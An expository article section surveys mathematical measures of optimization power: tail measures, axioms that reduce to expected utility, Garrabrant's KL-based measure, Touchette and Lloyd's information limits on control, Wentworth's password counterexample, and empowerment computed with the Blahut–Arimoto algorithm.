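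One of Wentworth's readers imagined a world with 2<sup>100</sup> possible states and a person who likes three-quarters of them. Confining the world to those states reduces the number of bits needed to specify its state from 100 to 99.58, however much the person cares about the difference. Wentworth saw this as an advantage, because a large target is easy to hit, and argued that compression gives a meaningful way to call a change large or small. But the 0.42 bits saved is the tail measure for reaching a liked state. Wentworth's own code saves 0.25 bits if liked states are worth 1 and the others 0, and 2.5 bits if liked states are worth 10.

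The scale of the utilities might mean something for certain systems. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems pick better options more often but don't always pick the best one. The scale would then show how large a difference in utility must be before it has much effect on a system's choices. The reply was to ask where this scale would come from. We might infer it from how often a system chooses the worse of two options, but only for systems that make mistakes in this regular way.

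### Six conditions and what satisfies them

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, moved on from particular formulas to the conditions that any good one should meet. They consider a score $OP(p, p_a, u)$ that depends on the baseline distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that an action produces, and the utility function $u$. Their six formal conditions are:

1. *Continuity.* Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes to the score.
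2. *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the score.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If $p_a$ has the same expected utility as $p$, the score is zero.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* If one action has a higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
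6. *Convex-linearity.* The score of a gamble between two distributions is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds: $OP(p, \lambda p_a + (1-\lambda)p_b, u) = \lambda\,OP(p,p_a,u) + (1-\lambda)\,OP(p,p_b,u)$.

They also informally require that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should provide insights that are hard to get from utility directly, and it shouldn't break when an imaginary catastrophe is added to the list of outcomes.

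The tail measure satisfies both invariance conditions and convex-linearity, but fails the other three. It violates the zero condition by giving the random draw a nonzero score, and strict monotonicity by scoring that draw above reaching X4 with certainty. It violates continuity because, as the utility of X5 rises smoothly from 5 to 6, the score for reaching X6 stays at 2 bits until the two states tie, then drops at once to 1.42. The share-of-utility formula fails the same three conditions. Altair's ratio fails invariance under translation.

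Their Proposition 1 shows that a measure meets all six conditions only if it has the form

$$OP(p,p_a,u) = c\,\big(E_{p_a}[u] - E_p[u]\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive number. It can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. It must also shrink in proportion when someone scales up the utilities, so that the score stays the same.

The proof is short. Convex-linearity means that the score of a distribution is the average of the scores of its individual outcomes, so each outcome has a number of its own, $v(x)$. Strict monotonicity means that averaging $v$ puts all gambles in the same order as averaging $u$. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the basic result about expected utility, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. So $v$ is just the original utility function on another scale. The zero condition puts the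 zero point at the baseline's expected utility, which leaves only the unit, $c$, to choose. (We have to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. Otherwise, shrinking the utilities toward zero would force every score to be zero, by continuity.)

One choice is to divide the gain by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Getting X6 for certain then scores 2.5/7, or about 0.36, and getting X7 for certain scores 0.5. These figures are consistent, but they aren't bits. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested replacing bits with something linear in utility. For weak optimizers, the reader suggested counting standard deviations above the baseline average, which gives 1.09 for X6 and 1.53 for X7. For strong optimizers, the suggestion was to use the fraction of the way from the baseline average to the maximum, which gives 0.71 and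 1. Except when the divisor is zero, both of the reader's measures have the form in Proposition 1.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore conclude that their conditions more or less restate expected utility. They regard this as moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure can meet all six. They don't regard it as proof, because $c$ might depend on the baseline and the utilities in a subtle and informative way. There is little room for this, because in any one situation $c$ is the same for every action, so it could add information only when we compare different situations or goals.

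One reader questioned the conditions themselves. Suppose you want to maximize your income, and a menial job would pay more than successfully robbing someone at gunpoint. Strict monotonicity implies that the job takes more optimization power, which seems odd because the robbery is surely harder. The reply on *Optimisation Measures* was that this view is reasonable if we want to measure how hard an outcome is to achieve. But we might want to credit only useful optimization, in which case a difficult robbery that earns little isn't very impressive. The zero and monotonicity conditions could perhaps be dropped, but only with an argument about what the measure should capture.

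### Garrabrant's measure

If all six conditions lead back to expected utility, an alternative is to drop one. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel drop convex-linearity, following an idea from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. It begins with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from its baseline, whether for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well. Any disturbance beyond that is wasted motion. Using KL divergence to measure disturbance gives

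$$OP(p,p_a,u) = \min_{p'\,:\;E_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,E_{p_a}[u]} D(p' \,\|\, p).$$

A system that always reaches X6 moves all the probability there, a disturbance of 3 bits, but other distributions with an expected utility of 6 are much closer to the baseline. The closest gives X7 a probability of about 49%, X6 25%, X5 13% and so on, roughly halving with each step down. It diverges from the baseline by about 1.0 bit, so the system scores about 1.0 bit, compared with 2 bits on the tail measure. A system that always reaches X7 scores 3 bits on both measures, because no other distribution has as high an expected utility.

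The two figures for X6 correspond to different events. A single random draw is at least as good as X6 with probability ¼, or 2 bits. Garrabrant's measure concerns the average over many draws, like the hundred cards from the doctored deck. With repeated draws from the baseline, the chance of averaging a utility of at least 6 roughly halves with each additional draw.

The order of the distributions in the divergence matters. *Optimisation Measures* puts the baseline first, as $D(p\,\|\,p')$, which gives X6 a similar score of 1.07 bits. But if X7 is certain, its score becomes infinite, because it rules out states that the baseline allows. The formula above avoids this by putting the baseline second.

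The formula covers only improvements, so it needs a counterpart for actions that lower expected utility. For deliberate harm, the natural choice is minus the size of the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as badly. Suppose again that X7 is worth ten trillion. The baseline has a one-in-eight chance of X7, so its expected utility is about 1.25 trillion. A system that steers the world to X6 for certain gets a utility of only 6. Removing X7 from the baseline and leaving the other seven states equally likely would do at least as badly. That change is a divergence of log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, so the system scores about −0.19.

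For accidental damage, *Optimisation Measures* instead uses the smallest disturbance that would make the world as good as the baseline again. Here that means moving about an eighth of the probability from X6 back to X7. With the divergence's arguments in the order that article uses, the loss is again 0.19 bits.

| Result | Tail measure | Garrabrant, X7 worth 7 | Garrabrant, X7 worth ten trillion |
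|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of X4 or X7 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Certain X6 | 2 | 1.01 | −0.19 |
| Certain X7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This resolves Armstrong's problem. The gamble scores lower than a guaranteed X6 when X7 is worth 7, and higher when X7 is worth ten trillion. The random draw scores zero, as it should. But a guaranteed X7 scores 3 bits in both cases, so the score still doesn't show how valuable the best outcome is. For any one goal and baseline, the measure ranks actions in the same order as expected utility, but it adds a unit that doesn't depend on how we scale the utilities.

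The drawback is that the score for an uncertain result is no longer the average of the scores for its possible outcomes. Reaching X4 for certain scores about 0.03 bits and reaching X7 for certain scores 3, which average about 1.52, but an even chance of the two scores 0.60. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of the information in a single event. So someone who sees a system reach X6 once can't score it without knowing how often it would have ended up somewhere else.

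### Several steps, and the authors' doubts

Everything so far concerns a single action. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought that sequences of actions were the most interesting direction for further work, and suggested requiring that the scores of successive steps add up to the score for the whole. If a process moves the world from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and then to $p_3$, this means

$$OP(p_1,p_3,u) = OP(p_1,p_2,u) + OP(p_2,p_3,u).$$

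This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a process first narrows the eight states to the best four, all equally likely, and then narrows those to X7. The whole change is worth 3 bits on both the tail measure and Garrabrant's. Taken separately, the steps score 1.85 and 2 bits on the tail measure, which add up to more than 3, and 0.60 and 2 bits on Garrabrant's, which add up to less. If we instead divide each gain in utility by the difference between the best and worst states, the steps score 2/7 and 1.5/7, which add up to the correct total of 0.5. Of these three measures, only the last meets the condition, and it is expected utility on a fixed scale, which the authors were hoping to improve on.

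A ranking alone is even less useful for judging sequences of states. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), written after a project at the research program AI Safety Camp, points out that we can't average ranks over time. We can only pick out something like the best, worst or median state that an agent passes through. Judging by the best state favors an agent that reaches a peak once and then lets conditions worsen, while judging by the worst favors one that keeps things stable. We could use the tail measure to give each state a number of bits and add these up, but then we would be comparing agents by their total reward and would have turned the ordering into a set of values.

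Altair responded that nothing needs to be added up, because only the final state matters. If an agent cares about having done something in the past, its memory of doing so is part of the final state. This seems to work if the ranking covers the whole system, including the agent's mind. But it doesn't work if we rank only the agent's surroundings, which is the natural choice for comparing different agents in the same environment.

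MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel have doubts about the whole project. They suggest that utility functions may already be the right concept because they measure optimization directly, whereas Shannon had to derive a measure of information from probabilities. Or the right concept may be an ordering without utilities, as Altair thinks. They also think it may be a mistake to copy the form of information theory, and better to start from clear practical uses, which would show whether a proposed measure was any good.

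The last worry is probably the most important, because different uses require different conditions. To detect an optimizer from one observed result, we need a score for individual outcomes, which convex-linearity provides. To compare risky plans, we need strict monotonicity, so that a better plan never gets a lower score. Proposition 1 shows that requiring both, together with the other conditions, leads to expected utility.

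## Measuring by control: how much uncertainty is removed, and what information that takes

Unlike the measures described so far, a third approach needs no ranking of outcomes or utility function, because it measures only how predictable the result is. Daniel C, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of building a house. The raw materials may start out in many different places, but they all end up where the architect's plans put them. On this view, optimizing means funneling many possible starting states into a few final ones. Entropy measures how widely a system's possible states are spread, so theorems about information can establish limits on how much funneling a process can do and how much information it needs.

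### Many beginnings, few endings

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from anywhere in a broad "basin" of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. Flint treats a builder and the materials as one system, which is optimizing if the whole tends toward a finished house, rather than looking for a separate mind or engine that does the optimizing.

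The definition doesn't specify how small the target has to be. One reader asked whether a system would still qualify if its target had only one state fewer than the full set of available states, and whether the ratio of the two sets' sizes could measure optimizing power. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a figure in bits. A process that takes 1,000 equally likely states to a single state scores about 10 bits, and one that takes them to 999 equally likely states scores about 0.0014 bits. When the states aren't equally likely, the natural generalization is the fall in entropy, $H(X) - H(Y)$, where $X$ is the starting state and $Y$ is the final state.

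A marble in a bowl satisfies Flint's definition, since it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", because people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. The marble's entropy falls equally whether or not anyone is standing next to the bowl. So before crediting an agent with a fall in entropy, we need to know how much of it would have happened if the agent had observed nothing.

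### What seeing adds

Earplugs reduce noise without responding to it, while noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave that cancels it. Earplugs are like a blind policy, whose action doesn't depend on the state of the environment, and the headphones are like a sighted policy, whose action does. Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. The mutual information between the state and the action, $I(X;A)$, measures how much the action depends on the state, and is zero for a blind policy.

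Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit of this information can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind policy could remove. In symbols,

$$H(X) - H(Y) \le B + I(X;A),$$

where $B$ is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy could produce from any starting distribution. For the marble, $B$ already covers everything that the bowl does.

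The simplest case is a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails, where the only actions are to leave it alone or turn it over. Neither action makes the result more predictable for someone who hasn't looked, so $B$ is zero. Someone who looks gains one bit of information and can turn over every tail, so the coin always ends up heads and its entropy falls by one bit. If they look through a sensor that is wrong 11% of the time, they gain only about half a bit. The coin then ends up heads 89% of the time, and its entropy falls by the same amount.

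Information makes an extra fall in entropy possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the coin initially shows heads 90% of the time. Someone who obeys the same sensor will leave it showing heads only 89% of the time, so its entropy rises slightly, even though their actions share about 0.2 bits of information with the coin.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, analyze a controller that moves an object toward a target by the measured distance between them. Suppose a cart could be anywhere on an 8-meter track, and a sensor provides 3 bits of information by reporting which 1-meter segment it is in. After the controller moves the cart, its position is uncertain by only 1 meter, so the entropy falls by 3 bits. A sensor with bell-shaped noise is harder to use well. If the noise is as large as the initial uncertainty, the measurement provides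 half a bit of information, but a controller that corrects for the full measured distance removes no entropy, because it replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's noise. Correcting for half the measured distance removes the full half bit.

### The proof

The key to the 2004 proof is that a sighted policy is a mixture of blind ones. On the occasions when a sighted policy takes a particular action $a$, it does exactly what a blind policy that always takes $a$ would do. Only the starting distribution differs, because the sighted policy has selected the states in which it takes $a$. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

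1. On the occasions when the policy takes action $a$, the entropy can't fall by more than $B$, since $B$ is the most that a blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. So $H(Y \mid a) \ge H(X \mid a) - B$.
2. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: $H(Y \mid A) \ge H(X \mid A) - B$.
3. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so $H(Y) \ge H(Y \mid A)$. Therefore $H(Y) \ge H(X \mid A) - B$.
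4. Subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives $H(X) - H(Y) \le B + H(X) - H(X \mid A)$. The last two terms are the mutual information $I(X;A)$.

The coin example meets the limit exactly, so no stricter limit can hold for every system. But in many systems, the limit is far from what a policy can achieve.

### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, uses a game in which a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random and the player submits a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible.

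A player who sees nothing should submit any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, because it results when the computer picks 00000 or 11111, and each of the other 30 strings has probability 1/32. The entropy is 30/32 × 5 + 2/32 × 4, or about 4.94 bits, barely below the original 5. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones. Two of the 32 strings now produce a match, which lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. Each further bit the player sees doubles the number of matches.

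| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed | Information we can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column uses the theorem in reverse. If we know only how far the entropy fell, we can conclude that the player's actions share at least $H(X) - H(Y) - B$ bits with the computer's string. In this game $B$ is 1 bit. A blind player who always submits 11111 merges two strings into one, which can remove at most one bit. It removes the full bit when the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, each half the time.

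A player who sees four bits removes 2.17 bits of entropy, so we can infer only 1.17 bits of information. Some of the gap comes from step 3 of the proof, which ignores whatever the action reveals about the output. Including that raises the figure to 3.06 bits, but it requires watching the player's actions as well as the results, and someone who can do that could probably work out the mutual information directly. Changing the starting distribution can also raise the figure. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the four-bit player matches every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so we can infer 3 bits.

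A player can also have information without using it to reduce entropy. If a player sees the whole string and submits its exact opposite, such as 10011 for 01100, the submission contains all five bits of information about the string. But the two strings never match, so the entropy doesn't fall.

### Why the blind policy gets to choose its starting point

The inequality would be false under the more natural comparison, between a sighted policy and the best blind policy in the same situation. *Proof Explained* shows this with a harsher version of the game, in which a match still produces 00000 but a wrong answer now produces one of the other 31 strings at random.

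Suppose the computer picks between two strings, each with probability ½. A player who sees which one it picked uses one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, and the output's entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48 bits, a "reduction" of −2.48 bits. If we used this figure in place of $B$, the theorem would limit the sighted player's reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but that player removes 1 bit.

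One bit of information was worth 3.48 bits here because it told the player exactly which string to submit. The player was then in the same position as a blind player facing a computer that always picks the same string, who keeps the entropy at zero. The theorem gives the right value, $B = 0$, because it includes starting points like this. The harsher game also allows stronger inferences. If the computer picks only strings ending in 1, the four-bit player again removes 4 bits, and we can now infer all 4 bits of the player's information.

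In some systems $B$ is negative, so a policy needs information to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow quickly. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at each step whatever the controller does, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep that uncertainty constant, and more to reduce it.

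The theorem covers only one step. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the multi-step version is very weak. It guarantees only that some policy stays within the sum of the one-step limits. Other policies may exceed that sum because the sum omits correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd (2004) handle continuous control by conditioning every quantity on the controller's past actions, so that only new information counts.

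### Where the entropy goes

As with Yudkowsky's switch, an optimizer can lower the entropy of only part of the world, because the laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so two different states of the universe can't become the same state. Daniel C distinguishes three ways an agent can lower a system's entropy without lowering the total. It can release waste heat into its surroundings, take the entropy into its own memory by measuring, or use up mutual information it already shares with the system.

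The coin illustrates the last two. The coin starts with one bit of entropy, and the agent's memory starts blank. After the agent looks, its memory holds a copy of the coin's state. To an outside observer, the coin and the memory are each uncertain, but they always match, so together they still have one bit of entropy. The agent then turns the coin to heads if necessary. This breaks the match and leaves the coin with no entropy and the memory with one bit, so the total is still one bit. Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 proof relied on this conservation of entropy in a closed system. They compare a sighted controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by watching them.

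Daniel C also objects that entropy depends on someone's probabilities, though a demon's capacity to sort gas shouldn't depend on what an observer believes about its memory. Daniel C would instead measure a state by the length of the shortest program that generates a description of it, as Kosoy does for policies, because that length doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. *Proof Explained* lists a version of the theorem for program lengths as an open problem, and a reader sketched a counterexample to the most direct translation.

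### Wentworth's conjecture

John Wentworth similarly asked how many more bits of optimization an agent can perform if it observes one more bit. Wentworth conjectured that the answer is at most one, but defined optimization differently from Touchette and Lloyd. Suppose the agent receives a randomly chosen goal and acts on it, and someone who sees only the outcome tries to infer the goal. The number of bits of optimization is the mutual information between goal and outcome, maximized over the ways the agent could act. For an agent that observes nothing, this is the channel capacity from its actions to the outcome.

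Suppose an environment has a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if its choice matches the hidden bit and 1 otherwise. An agent that can't see the hidden bit can't change the outcome's probabilities, so it performs zero bits of optimization. An agent that sees the bit can produce either outcome at will, so it performs one bit. Observing one bit has added one bit of optimization, as the conjecture predicts.

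Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on readers' suggestions. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message but has a random 50-bit password. If the agent enters the right password, the outcome is its message. Otherwise the outcome is zero. An agent that doesn't know the password gets through with probability 2<sup>−50</sup>, so it can transmit about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that knows the password can transmit about a million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of optimization, and lengthening the message can increase the gain without limit.

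Wentworth suspected there might still be a limit relative to what a blind agent can do. An agent that can't see a bit can guess it and be right half the time, so seeing the bit might at most roughly double its power. Doubling can't be the whole rule, since power goes from zero to one in the hidden-bit example. Another participant saw no reason to expect any limit.

### Why the two results are compatible

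The password example does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the two results measure different things. Wentworth counts the outcomes an agent could choose between as its goal changes, while Touchette and Lloyd measure how predictable the outcome is under one fixed policy. An agent that always enters a wrong password always gets zero, so its outcome is perfectly predictable even though the agent has no choice about it. Knowing the password gives the agent a million bits' worth of options but can't make the outcome any more predictable.

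We can change the example so that the password does affect entropy. Suppose a computer contains a random million-bit file, and entering the right password overwrites it with zeros, while a wrong one leaves it alone. An agent that knows the password removes a million bits of entropy, and one that has to guess removes practically none. The theorem still holds because $B$ is defined over all starting distributions, including one in which the password never varies. A blind policy that always enters that fixed password removes a million bits, so $B$ is at least a million, and the sighted agent's limit is at least a million bits plus another 50.

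This makes the theorem less informative. Its bound of one extra bit per bit observed compares the agent with a blind policy that has the most favorable starting point possible. A few bits of information can still make an enormous difference, under either measure, compared with a blind policy in the agent's actual situation.

### Knowing the rules as well as the state

Several readers thought the password was given too much credit. One imagined stealing a rich player's account in an online game. The account details might be only 40 bits, but they would be useless to someone who knew nothing about the game. Another argued that a switch that selects between two possible futures gives its user only one bit of optimization, and that whoever built the switch did the rest of the optimization by reducing the possible futures to two.

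A third reader tried to count this background knowledge by modeling the world as a string of $N$ bits that changes according to reversible rules. A rule has to specify which bits it acts on, and each bit's address takes $\log_2 N$ bits. A rule that moves one bit of the agent's message into place if a password bit is correct needs four addresses. If the world has 2<sup>30</sup> bits, about a billion, each bit of message requires 120 bits of rules. A million-bit message requires 120 million bits of rules, so an agent that has to know them all needs far more information than it gains in control.

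But rules with a regular pattern are much shorter than this. "Do the same for the next million positions" replaces the list of addresses and shrinks the whole rule to about 140 bits. The reader therefore agreed with Wentworth that one bit can unlock any amount of optimization, even in a reversible world, as long as the world already contains something that works like a lock. Wentworth defended the original example by pointing out that a small amount of real knowledge often has large effects. Knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, allows people to produce huge quantities of food and explosives. A reader replied that this is knowledge of the laws of nature, not of the state of the world.

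Touchette and Lloyd's theorem counts only knowledge of the state. The player in the guessing game also has to know how the computer responds to a match, but $I(X;A)$ does not measure that knowledge, and *Proof Explained* identifies this as a gap to fill. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the opposite case, in which the agent can always see the state and is uncertain only about the rules.

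Their environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions. Each action in each state leads to the next state with certain probabilities, and someone who knows nothing about these probabilities treats every possible set of them as equally likely. The agent receives a reward that depends on the state, and its policy assigns one action to each state. There are $m^n$ such policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal provides exactly

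$$\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment. With three states and two actions there are eight policies, so the figure is 3 bits. With ten states and four actions it is 20.

The proof has two parts. First, every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. If policy 1 is best in some environment, we can create another environment by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions wherever they differ, and policy 2 will be best there. Second, ties between policies are so rare that they have zero probability. The policies therefore divide the possible environments into $m^n$ equal parts, and knowing the optimal policy tells us which part we are in. This is true whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average or a sum that discounts later rewards. (If the period is a single step, every state must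 be a possible starting point.)

The figure is $n \log_2 m$ bits whatever the agent's goal, provided that the reward isn't the same in every state. Reversing the rewards, so that the agent seeks out what it used to avoid, doesn't change it. The figure also equals the tail measure of an optimal policy when the baseline is a policy chosen uniformly at random, since exactly one policy in $m^n$ is optimal. This information is far from a complete model of the environment, because the probabilities are continuous and no finite number of bits could specify them all exactly. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent stores the information or where it came from; a designer could have built in the right action for each state.

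The result also depends on strict assumptions. The policy must be optimal, never act at random and use no memory, and the agent must see the full state. Harwood and colleagues list all of these as restrictions to relax, and the first matters most, because real agents are rarely optimal. They extend the result to any starting beliefs that treat the actions symmetrically, but prior knowledge can break that symmetry. Someone who already knows that the brake pedal slows a car learns less from seeing a good driver use it, so the figure would be lower. For agents that can't see the full state, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a different kind of result, that robust performance requires a memory that functions like a set of beliefs about the hidden state.

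### Predictable is not the same as good

An obvious objection to measuring optimization by entropy is that, as with Yudkowsky's switch, entropy falls just as far when the result is a disaster. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) acknowledge that control involves more than limiting entropy, but they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. In Wentworth's description-length version of utility maximization, low entropy is also only part of the task, and the other part is to make the world resemble a particular model.

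Optimizing well doesn't always require low entropy. A poker player who responds to every raise the same way is easy to exploit, so the best strategy is often to raise, call or fold with certain probabilities. A player who follows those probabilities exactly is playing well, but their behavior has high entropy.

The theorem becomes trivial if we replace entropy with expected utility, which is the natural remedy. A reader of *Proof Explained* pointed out that a sighted policy could then never beat the blind term. If we let a blind policy choose its starting state, it can always use the combination of state and action that produces the largest gain in utility. In the password example, this means only that an agent can't do better than one that knows the password. Other extensions have been more successful. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg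 with extending the analysis to convex cost functions.

In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail proved a version of the theorem for agents with a goal, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol extensively for the proofs. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the poker player's ideal mixture. A policy's loss is the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the distribution of outcomes the policy produces, averaged over the situations it might face. The theorem shows that a policy's loss can fall below that of the best blind policy by at most the mutual information between the policy's actions and its situation, plus a correction term.

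In one example, an agent needs to go out when there is a 50% chance of rain. It can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home, and it succeeds if it goes out with the umbrella when it rains or without it when it doesn't. The best blind policy is to flip a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. A policy that makes the right choice 99% of the time has a loss of 0.014 bits. This improvement is large enough to prove, by the theorem, that the agent's actions depend on the weather.

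We can't learn anything about this agent from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. The weather has 1 bit of entropy, and the agent's success or failure has 0.08, so the agent has removed 0.92 bits. But a blind agent can remove the whole bit by staying at home, because it is then certain to fail. Under the new measure, staying at home has an infinite loss, since it never produces the outcome the goal requires.

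The new theorem has the drawback of needing a correction term. An agent can make the right choice 99% of the time with only 0.92 bits of information about the weather, yet its loss is 0.99 bits lower than the blind policy's, so a limit of one bit of improvement per bit of information would be false. The theorem's advantage is that it compares the agent with a blind policy in the same situation, not in the most favorable one, and so treats the password more sensibly. If the goal is to send one particular message, a blind agent has a 2<sup>−50</sup> chance of success and a loss of 50 bits, while an agent that knows the password has a loss of zero. Fifty bits of information therefore give an improvement of 50 bits, however long the message is.

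The baseline is also easier to calculate. Finding $B$ means searching through every possible starting distribution, whereas the Dovetail fellow gives a procedure that converges on the best blind policy, provided that every outcome the goal calls for is achievable in every situation. But someone has to specify the goal distribution before measuring anything, and entropy was appealing because it didn't require knowing what the optimizer was trying to achieve.

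## Measuring by options: empowerment

Measuring optimization by entropy doesn't require knowing what the optimizer wants, but it scores reliable failure as highly as success. Another way to leave out the goal is to measure what an agent could bring about, whatever it wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that many things creatures pursue are valuable because they widen the range of possible actions. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move to new places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. In the board game Othello, a player with more available moves is usually better off. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in a 2013 survey with the same short title, add that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

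Klyubin and colleagues define an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from its actions to what it later senses:

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the agent's sensor reading afterwards. If the agent can sense everything relevant, this reading is the resulting state. The agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to what happens along the way. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose the sequence.

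### Counting what the agent can reach

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin and colleagues place an agent on an endless grid. It can stay where it is or move one cell in any of four directions, and it senses its position. Each action leads to exactly one cell, so knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the result, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final position. That entropy is highest when the agent makes every reachable cell equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells. For one step this is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but these reach only 13 different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

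If the agent is in the corner of a walled grid, two of its moves run into walls and leave it where it was, just as staying does. Its five actions have only three different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Random effects don't count as options. Suppose the agent in the open also has a button that sends it to one of the same five cells at random. Its empowerment remains log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because the entropy of its position can't exceed that, and the agent can already reach that limit without the button. If the button were its only action, its empowerment would be zero. A button that sent it to one of a thousand distant cells at random would add only one option, because the agent could tell afterwards that the button had been pressed but couldn't choose among the cells. Its empowerment would then be log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

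### Potential and achieved influence

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. The tail measure depends only on the agent's actual behavior, so an agent can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose the eight-state world settles into a random state unless the agent intervenes. The agent has eight buttons, each of which puts the world in a different state, but it presses none. Its empowerment is 3 bits, while its tail measure averages 1.09 bits, the same as if the agent didn't exist.

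| System | Tail measure | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1.09 on average | 0 |
| Could set any state, does nothing | 1.09 on average | 3 |
| Could set any state, always sets X7 | 3 | 3 |
| Always sets X7, can do nothing else | 3 | 0 |

The tail measure is needed to explain how the world reached X7, but the idle agent's empowerment is more useful for deciding whether to leave the agent unguarded.

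*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effective empowerment, the mutual information between actions and outcomes that a particular way of acting produces, from potential empowerment, the maximum over all ways of acting. The idle agent has 3 bits of potential empowerment and no effective empowerment. The agent that always sets X7 also has no effective empowerment because it always takes the same action, so the outcome provides no information about which action it took. Effective empowerment measures how much differences in an agent's behavior affect the outcome, so an excellent optimizer with one fixed goal may score zero.

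### How to compute it

When actions have uncertain results, counting reachable states isn't enough, and the standard method for small problems is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate the average distribution of outcomes that these probabilities produce.
3. For each sequence, calculate the KL divergence, $d$, of its own outcome distribution from that average. Sequences with unusual results have a large $d$.
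4. Multiply each sequence's probability by $2^d$ and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mutual information stops rising.

In the corner of the grid, each of the five actions starts with a probability of 1/5. The agent therefore stays in the corner with probability 3/5 and reaches each neighboring cell with probability 1/5, which gives a mutual information of 1.37 bits. The three actions that leave it in the corner have a $d$ of log₂(5/3), and the two successful moves have a $d$ of log₂ 5. Step 4 changes the probabilities to 1/9 for each of the three actions that leave it in the corner and 1/3 for each of the two moves. The agent is now equally likely to end up in any of the three cells, and the mutual information is at its maximum of 1.58 bits.

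This maximization is concave, so it has no false peaks where the algorithm could get stuck. Each state is a separate problem, which *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) solves without using information from neighboring states. The difficulty is the number of sequences. With five actions, ten steps give nearly ten million sequences, even though they lead to only 221 cells on an open grid.

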